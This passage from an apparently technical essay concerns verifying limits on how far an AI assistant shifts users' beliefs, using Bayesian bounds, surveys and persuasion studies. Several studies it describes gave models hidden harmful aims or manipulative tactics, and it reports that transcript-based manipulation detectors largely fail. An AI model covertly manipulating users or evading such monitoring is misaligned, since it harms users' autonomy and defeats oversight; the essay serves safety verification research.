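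These bounds also need some limit on c, and persuasion by interpretation changes what receivers think a message or a fact means. If receivers will accept any interpretation, the set of likelihoods is vacuous and the only remaining limit is Schwartzstein and Sunderam's cap, which depends on how well people could explain the facts before the AI offered its own explanation.

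## Evidence for choosing the set of priors

A guarantee that depends on Γ protects only the people whose priors are in Γ, no matter how receivers interpret the AI. A verifier who leaves a prior out therefore needs a reason to think that hardly anybody holds it.

The verifier needs to know only the highest prior to set an upper limit on belief, but needs to know more to bound the shift in belief, because people with priors near the middle move furthest. To lower the original migraine assistant's shift bound from 27 points to 20, the verifier would have to show that nobody starts out between 16% and 64% sure that the supplement works. A survey seems unlikely to show that for a supplement most people have never heard of.

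### Asking people

The obvious way to learn what people believe is to ask them. Agranov and Detkova (2025), in *How We Think Others Update Beliefs*, asked about 600 people in the United States how likely various factual statements were to be true, such as that rhino horn is made of the same protein as hair and nails. Participants were paid in a way that rewarded honest answers. They then received a hint about whether the statement was true and answered again, knowing whether the hint was right 65% or 90% of the time.

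On average, 22% of participants gave a statement a probability of exactly 0% or 100%, and for one statement 49% did. If the verifier took these answers literally, Γ would have to include priors of 0% and 100%, and a level bound would then rule nothing out. A shift bound could ignore these participants, because Bayes' rule never changes a probability of 0% or 100%.

But these people did lower their confidence when a hint contradicted them, to 63% on average, with a median of 80%. A Bayesian who ended at 80% would have started at 88% or 97%, depending on the accuracy of the hint. They hadn't answered carelessly either. Agranov and Detkova later offered them a choice between $10 for certain and $11 if their original answer was right, and about three quarters took the bet. For someone who cares only about average winnings, the bet is worth taking above 91% confidence.

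So "100%" seems to mean roughly "over 90%", and a verifier should probably treat it as a range. Doing so barely improves a level bound, which is almost as weak for priors up to 99% as it is for certainty. A survey also covers only the statements in it, while people can ask a chatbot about anything.

### Inferring priors from choices

Companies often have no survey but have many records of what people did. Maxwell Rosenthal's *Data-Driven Persuasion* works out how much such records reveal. For example, suppose a new prosecutor knows that the court convicts 40% of defendants, and that the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Unlike the judge, she doesn't know how often defendants are guilty, and she doesn't know what evidence earlier prosecutors presented.

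Posteriors average out to the prior, so

prior = 0.4 × (average belief in guilt for the convicted) + 0.6 × (average belief in guilt for the acquitted)

The first average must be between 0.5 and 1, and the second between 0 and 0.5. The prior must therefore be between 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.2 and 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. A prior of 0.2 fits prosecutors who won as many convictions as they could, so that only half of the convicted were guilty. A prior of 0.7 fits prosecutors who preferred acquittals, so that all of the convicted and half of the acquitted were guilty. Earlier prosecutors need not all have used the same methods, because only the two averages enter the equation.

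The prosecutor's safest policy is to plan for the lowest prior. She recommends conviction for every guilty defendant and 25% of innocent ones. If the prior is 0.2, she makes this recommendation for

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4

of defendants. Half of them are guilty, which is just enough for the judge. If the prior is higher, the recommendation is both more frequent and more convincing, so the conviction rate can only rise. At 0.7 it would be 77.5%.

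More generally, if people act when their belief reaches c, and a share α of them act, the prior can be anything from cα to α + c(1 − α).

| Belief needed to act | Share who act | Possible priors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 40% | 0.20 to 0.70 |
| 50% | 5% | 0.03 to 0.53 |
| 90% | 5% | 0.05 to 0.91 |
| 10% | 5% | 0.01 to 0.15 |

With a threshold of one half, the range is 50 points wide whatever people do. The range in the last row is narrow because people turned down something that required very little belief to accept.

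More detailed data on choices also narrows the range of possible priors. In one of Rosenthal's examples, people have three options, and their best choice changes when their belief reaches 1/2 and again at 2/3. If a third of them choose each option, the prior must be between 0.39 and 0.72. The width of this range is the average, across people, of the width of the range of beliefs that would lead to each person's choice. A company that records how much people would pay for a supplement therefore learns more than one that records only whether they buy it.

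The 40% helps the verifier much less than it helps the prosecutor. The range from 0.2 to 0.7 contains the worst prior for a shift bound at any likelihood ratio up to 16, so the bound is no lower than it would be without data. The earlier bound on how often a receiver can be persuaded to act is also uninformative, because the range extends past the judge's threshold.

The derivation also assumes that the judge's prior is correct. Suppose she starts out only 1% sure of guilt, although every defendant is in fact guilty. If the investigation proves guilt in 40% of cases and finds nothing in the rest, she convicts 40%. A judge who starts out 99% sure of guilt when every defendant is innocent also convicts 40%, if the investigation proves innocence in 60% of cases and finds nothing in the rest. Once priors can be wrong, the conviction rate rules out only priors that are certain of guilt or innocence.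 This seems a serious problem for a verifier, whose main worry is people with mistaken beliefs.

The prosecutor also faces a problem when there are more than two states. Suppose defendants can be innocent, guilty of a lesser offence, or guilty as charged, and convicting them is worth −2, −1 and +1 to the judge, respectively. The court convicts half of them. Perhaps half are innocent and a quarter are in each of the other groups. The prosecutor could then produce the same conviction rate by recommending conviction for everyone who isn't innocent, since the judge's gains and losses would balance exactly.

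But the record also fits a court where nobody is innocent and three quarters are guilty of the lesser offence. There, the same policy recommends conviction for everyone, and the judge convicts nobody because she expects to lose by following it. Rosenthal proved that with two actions and at least three states, no policy can guarantee the conviction rate in the data unless that rate is 0% or 100%. To guarantee it, the prosecutor would only need to learn how common each kind of defendant is among those the judge would rather acquit.

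The verifier can still use the linear programmes described earlier, because the possible priors form a flat-sided set with finitely many corners. In this example, though, those priors allow the share who are guilty as charged to be anything from 25% to 83%.

### Predicting how somebody else will update

A verifier might instead ask people to predict how someone with a different prior will respond. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020) show in *Information Validates the Prior* what they should predict if everyone is Bayesian.

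Suppose Anne is 20% sure of a claim and Bob is 80% sure, and Bob is about to hear from a source that is right 65% of the time. Anne uses her own prior to predict what the source will tell him, and his prior to predict how he will react. She expects him to end up 76% sure on average. If the source were right 90% of the time, she would expect 48%.

This is the earlier theorem that each of two people expects more information to bring the other's belief closer to their own on average, but not past it. With more than two states, the theorem requires that the ratio of Bob's prior to Anne's rise (or fall) steadily from the lowest state to the highest, and that higher messages be stronger evidence of higher states. Two states always satisfy both conditions.

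Agranov and Detkova tested the theorem by telling participants an earlier participant's prior and the accuracy of that person's hint, but not the hint itself. Participants who shared the prior correctly expected almost no change, on average, in that person's belief. When the priors differed, the gap averaged 40 points, and participants expected the gap between their own prior and the other person's belief to shrink to 27 points with the weaker hint and 25 with the stronger one.

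They got the direction right but barely distinguished a good source from a poor one. They made a clear distinction only when the priors were more than 40 points apart, and they made none on two politically charged statements.

The other people weren't Bayesian either, so this doesn't show a failure to understand them. Agranov and Detkova fitted a model to the answers and compared predicted with actual average posteriors for the stronger hint. The predictions were within 7 points of the actual averages except at the most extreme priors. The largest errors, about 12 points, came when one person was almost certain that a statement was true and the other was almost certain that it was false. In those cases, people expected their opponents to change their views more than they did.

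A verifier could reasonably ask human judges how an average receiver with a known prior would react. However, the participants knew the prior and the source's accuracy, which a verifier usually doesn't know. They also predicted averages, whereas a certificate requires the largest change.

### When people don't follow Bayes' rule

The model that best fitted the participants' own updating is one that Grether proposed in 1980:

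posterior odds = (prior odds)^c × (likelihood ratio)^d

Bayes' rule is the case where c and d are both 1. Agranov and Detkova estimated 0.55 for c and 0.46 for d, so people gave too little weight to both the hint and their prior beliefs. A hint with a likelihood ratio of 9 moved them as much as a hint with a ratio of about 2.7 should have.

People who respond weakly to evidence are safer than the Bayesian receivers in the formulas when messages are strong, but not when they are weak. The table gives the largest shift from any prior if everybody updated with these weights.

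| Likelihood ratio | Largest shift under Bayes' rule | Largest shift with the estimated weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 1.49 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

An assistant that respected the cap for a ten-point limit could still move someone from 87% to 70%. Most of that fall is unrelated to the message, because these receivers drift towards even odds whenever they reconsider a question. Even a reply with no information can move them by 13 points. The Bayesian bound is too low for ratios below about 2.4, which are the ratios a strict verifier would require.

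The model applies somewhat less well to the first two rows, because the hints had ratios of 1.9 and 9. Some of the drift may also be noise. If people's first answers are partly random, the estimate of c will be too low even when they give their real priors full weight. A control group that answers twice without hearing from the AI would show how much drift to expect from noise alone.

The weights are also averages, but a guarantee has to cover the person who reacts most. A receiver who gave their prior its full weight but counted every message twice would treat a ratio of 1.49 as 2.2 and could shift by 20 points. To cover such people, the verifier would need a set of values for c and d as well as a set of priors.

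People also update their beliefs about AI systems slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated assistant to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about images. The assistant's accuracy differed by task. Participants revised their estimates of it in the right direction, but at roughly half the Bayesian rate. Their estimates also carried over between tasks. Someone who finished a task with an estimate 10 points higher started the next with one 3 to 4 points higher.

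This matters because a receiver's opinion of the assistant determines the likelihood ratio they apply to its claims. Someone who thinks it is right 75% of the time multiplies their odds on a claim by 3 when the assistant asserts it, and someone who thinks it is right 79% of the time multiplies them by almost 3.8. An assistant that is good at grammar could therefore become more persuasive about supplements without changing anything it says about them. For the same reason, a survey of users' beliefs goes out of date as they use the product.

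### Measuring belief change directly

A verifier can let people talk to an AI and measure how far their opinions move, instead of starting from priors. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, did this with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation in which the model tried to persuade them.

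Compared with a control group, the average conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the model's side, and 15.2 points among those who disagreed at the start. The most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt moved people an estimated 15.9 points, and 26.5 among those who disagreed at the start. Giving the model information about the person added less than half a point. In a follow-up with one model, GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

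These averages can't support a guarantee for individuals. An average of 9.4 points could mean that everyone moved by 9.4, or that a tenth of people moved by 94 and nobody else moved. Agreement with a policy also isn't a probability, so Bayes' rule doesn't apply to it directly.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) gives a better idea of the spread. It introduces PUPPET, a set of conversations in which 1,035 people in the US and UK asked GPT-4o for everyday advice on topics such as investing or loneliness. In some conversations the model had a harmful hidden aim, such as making the person more dependent on it. In others it had a benign hidden aim or none. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

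The median change was close to zero, but the average absolute change was about 16 points, with a standard deviation of about 22. If the changes followed a bell curve, about one person in 20 would have moved by more than 43 points. A verifier who looked only at the median would have concluded that the conversations had almost no effect.

It was also hard to tell from a conversation whose rating had changed. Shen and colleagues gave four language models the transcript and the person's initial rating and asked them to predict the final one. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.38 to 0.46, where 1 would be perfect. The typical error was 20 to 22 points, hardly better than predicting the average change for everyone. Adding the person's demographics and personality scores made little difference.

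Existing tools for detecting manipulation did worse. Of the nine scores the researchers tried, only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with the size of the change, and the correlation was just 0.14. A verifier therefore can't yet replace human participants with an automatic reading of transcripts.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, shows how much the results depend on the topic and the country. It tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the US, UK and India, who had to form a view about a public policy, an investment or a fictitious health supplement (the last is relevant to the migraine example). One group talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. A second group talked to a model with the same goal but no such instructions. A third group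 read one-sided information cards.

On public policy and investments, both versions of the model changed people's minds more often than the cards did. On supplements, only the version with manipulative instructions did, and the version without them was worse than the cards at strengthening opinions people already held. Participants in India differed from those in the US or UK in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a bound that a verifier established with UK participants might not hold in India.

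In the policy conversations, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of the first model's replies and 8.8% of the second's, but the two models were about equally effective. Counting such tactics is therefore a poor substitute for measuring their effects.

The study's main measures don't translate easily into a limit on belief change. A "flip" means crossing the midpoint of the scale, so a move from 49 to 51 counts but a move from 5 to 45 doesn't. We therefore learn little from comparing flip rates about how far the most affected person moved.

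Beliefs may not be the right thing to measure, either, because a limit on what people believe doesn't necessarily limit what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects of AI conversations on political behaviour, and cites earlier research in which effects on attitudes and on behaviour didn't always match.

### A guarantee for 95% of people

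A survey can show that few people hold a prior, but not that nobody does. Suppose Γ contains the priors of at least 95% of users, and the verifier has certified that no message shifts any prior in Γ by more than δ. If the other assumptions are true, then no message, however rare, shifts those users' priors by more than δ. The guarantee does not cover the remaining users, who have the most unusual opinions and could number up to 50,000 in a population of a million.

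A fairly small survey can be enough to choose such a set. Suppose the verifier asks 59 randomly chosen users for their priors and takes the highest. The chance that all 59 come from the 95% of users with the lowest priors is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. The verifier can therefore be 95% confident that at least 95% of users have priors no higher than the highest answer. If that answer is 0.6, hearing "try it" from the original assistant raises those users' probability to at most 82%. To get a range with both a lower and an upper end, the verifier needs to ask 93 users.

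Each survey measures only one belief, though. If an assistant discusses 20 topics and the verifier leaves out a different 5% of users on each, the set may not include any user's beliefs on all 20. If the omissions are independent, it includes 36% of users on all 20. To protect 95% of users on every topic, the verifier could include 99.75% on each, which requires surveying about 1,200 people per topic instead of 59. That number doesn't account for the chance that one of the 20 surveys is misleading.

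The sample must also consist of people who would ask the question. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a supplement prevents migraines has probably seen an advert for it or heard about it from a friend, and may be more hopeful about it than the general public.

### Testing without a set of priors

The same arithmetic can be applied directly to belief changes. If 59 randomly chosen users talk to the assistant and the verifier records how much each user's beliefs change, then with 95% confidence, at least 95% of similar users would change no more than the largest change recorded. This doesn't require priors, Bayes' rule or knowledge of the AI's policy. The measured changes already include the effects of users misreading the assistant.

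The limit may be uncomfortably high. If changes followed a normal distribution with the same spread as in PUPPET, the largest of 59 would typically be around 55 points. A larger sample would lower the limit because the verifier would no longer have to use the largest change. With 1,035 people, the verifier could use roughly the 40th largest, which would be about 45 points. Part of that would be noise in people's answers, but the verifier can't tell how much from one person's answers.

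Rare events are harder to rule out. Even if none of 1,035 people moves by more than some amount, up to 0.3% of users might still do so. A short test would also miss the gradual drift into false beliefs that a sycophantic chatbot can cause over many rounds.

The main assumption is that future users and messages will resemble those in the test. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail badly. The researchers built a chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for ordinary purposes. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

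The eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. This corresponds to differences of 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a monthly payment of $1,500. Four in ten people in the first group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to encourage it. That explains only part of the small effect, because among people who got at least one persuasive conversation because of the instructions, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations.

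A bound from tests in which every conversation is persuasive may greatly overstate the effect in ordinary use. A guarantee about every message must still cover the full effect, because anyone who does have a persuasive conversation is exposed to it. Velez and colleagues also point out that their instructions were restrained, and that a company could train a model to be more persuasive instead of just giving it instructions.

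Tests can also underestimate influence. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a model with a harmful hidden aim. In half of the experiment, the interface pointed out manipulative tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation, and people moved 78% less towards the model's goal than people without these warnings. If a company tested its assistant with such warnings and later removed them, the average shift could be more than four times what the verifier had measured.

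A new version of the model could have a similar effect. Hackenburg and colleagues found that two similarly sized releases of GPT-4o, about seven months apart, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points. A statistical bound therefore needs a new test whenever the company changes the model or the interface. A bound based on Γ needs a new calculation if the policy changes, but it already covers messages that no test participant received.

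A verifier with enough money should probably do both, because the test can expose mistakes in the calculation. Each participant states their prior before the conversation. If participants whose priors are in Γ change their beliefs by more than δ, and a control group shows that ordinary noise can't explain the change, then the certificate is wrong about either the assistant's policy or how people respond to it.
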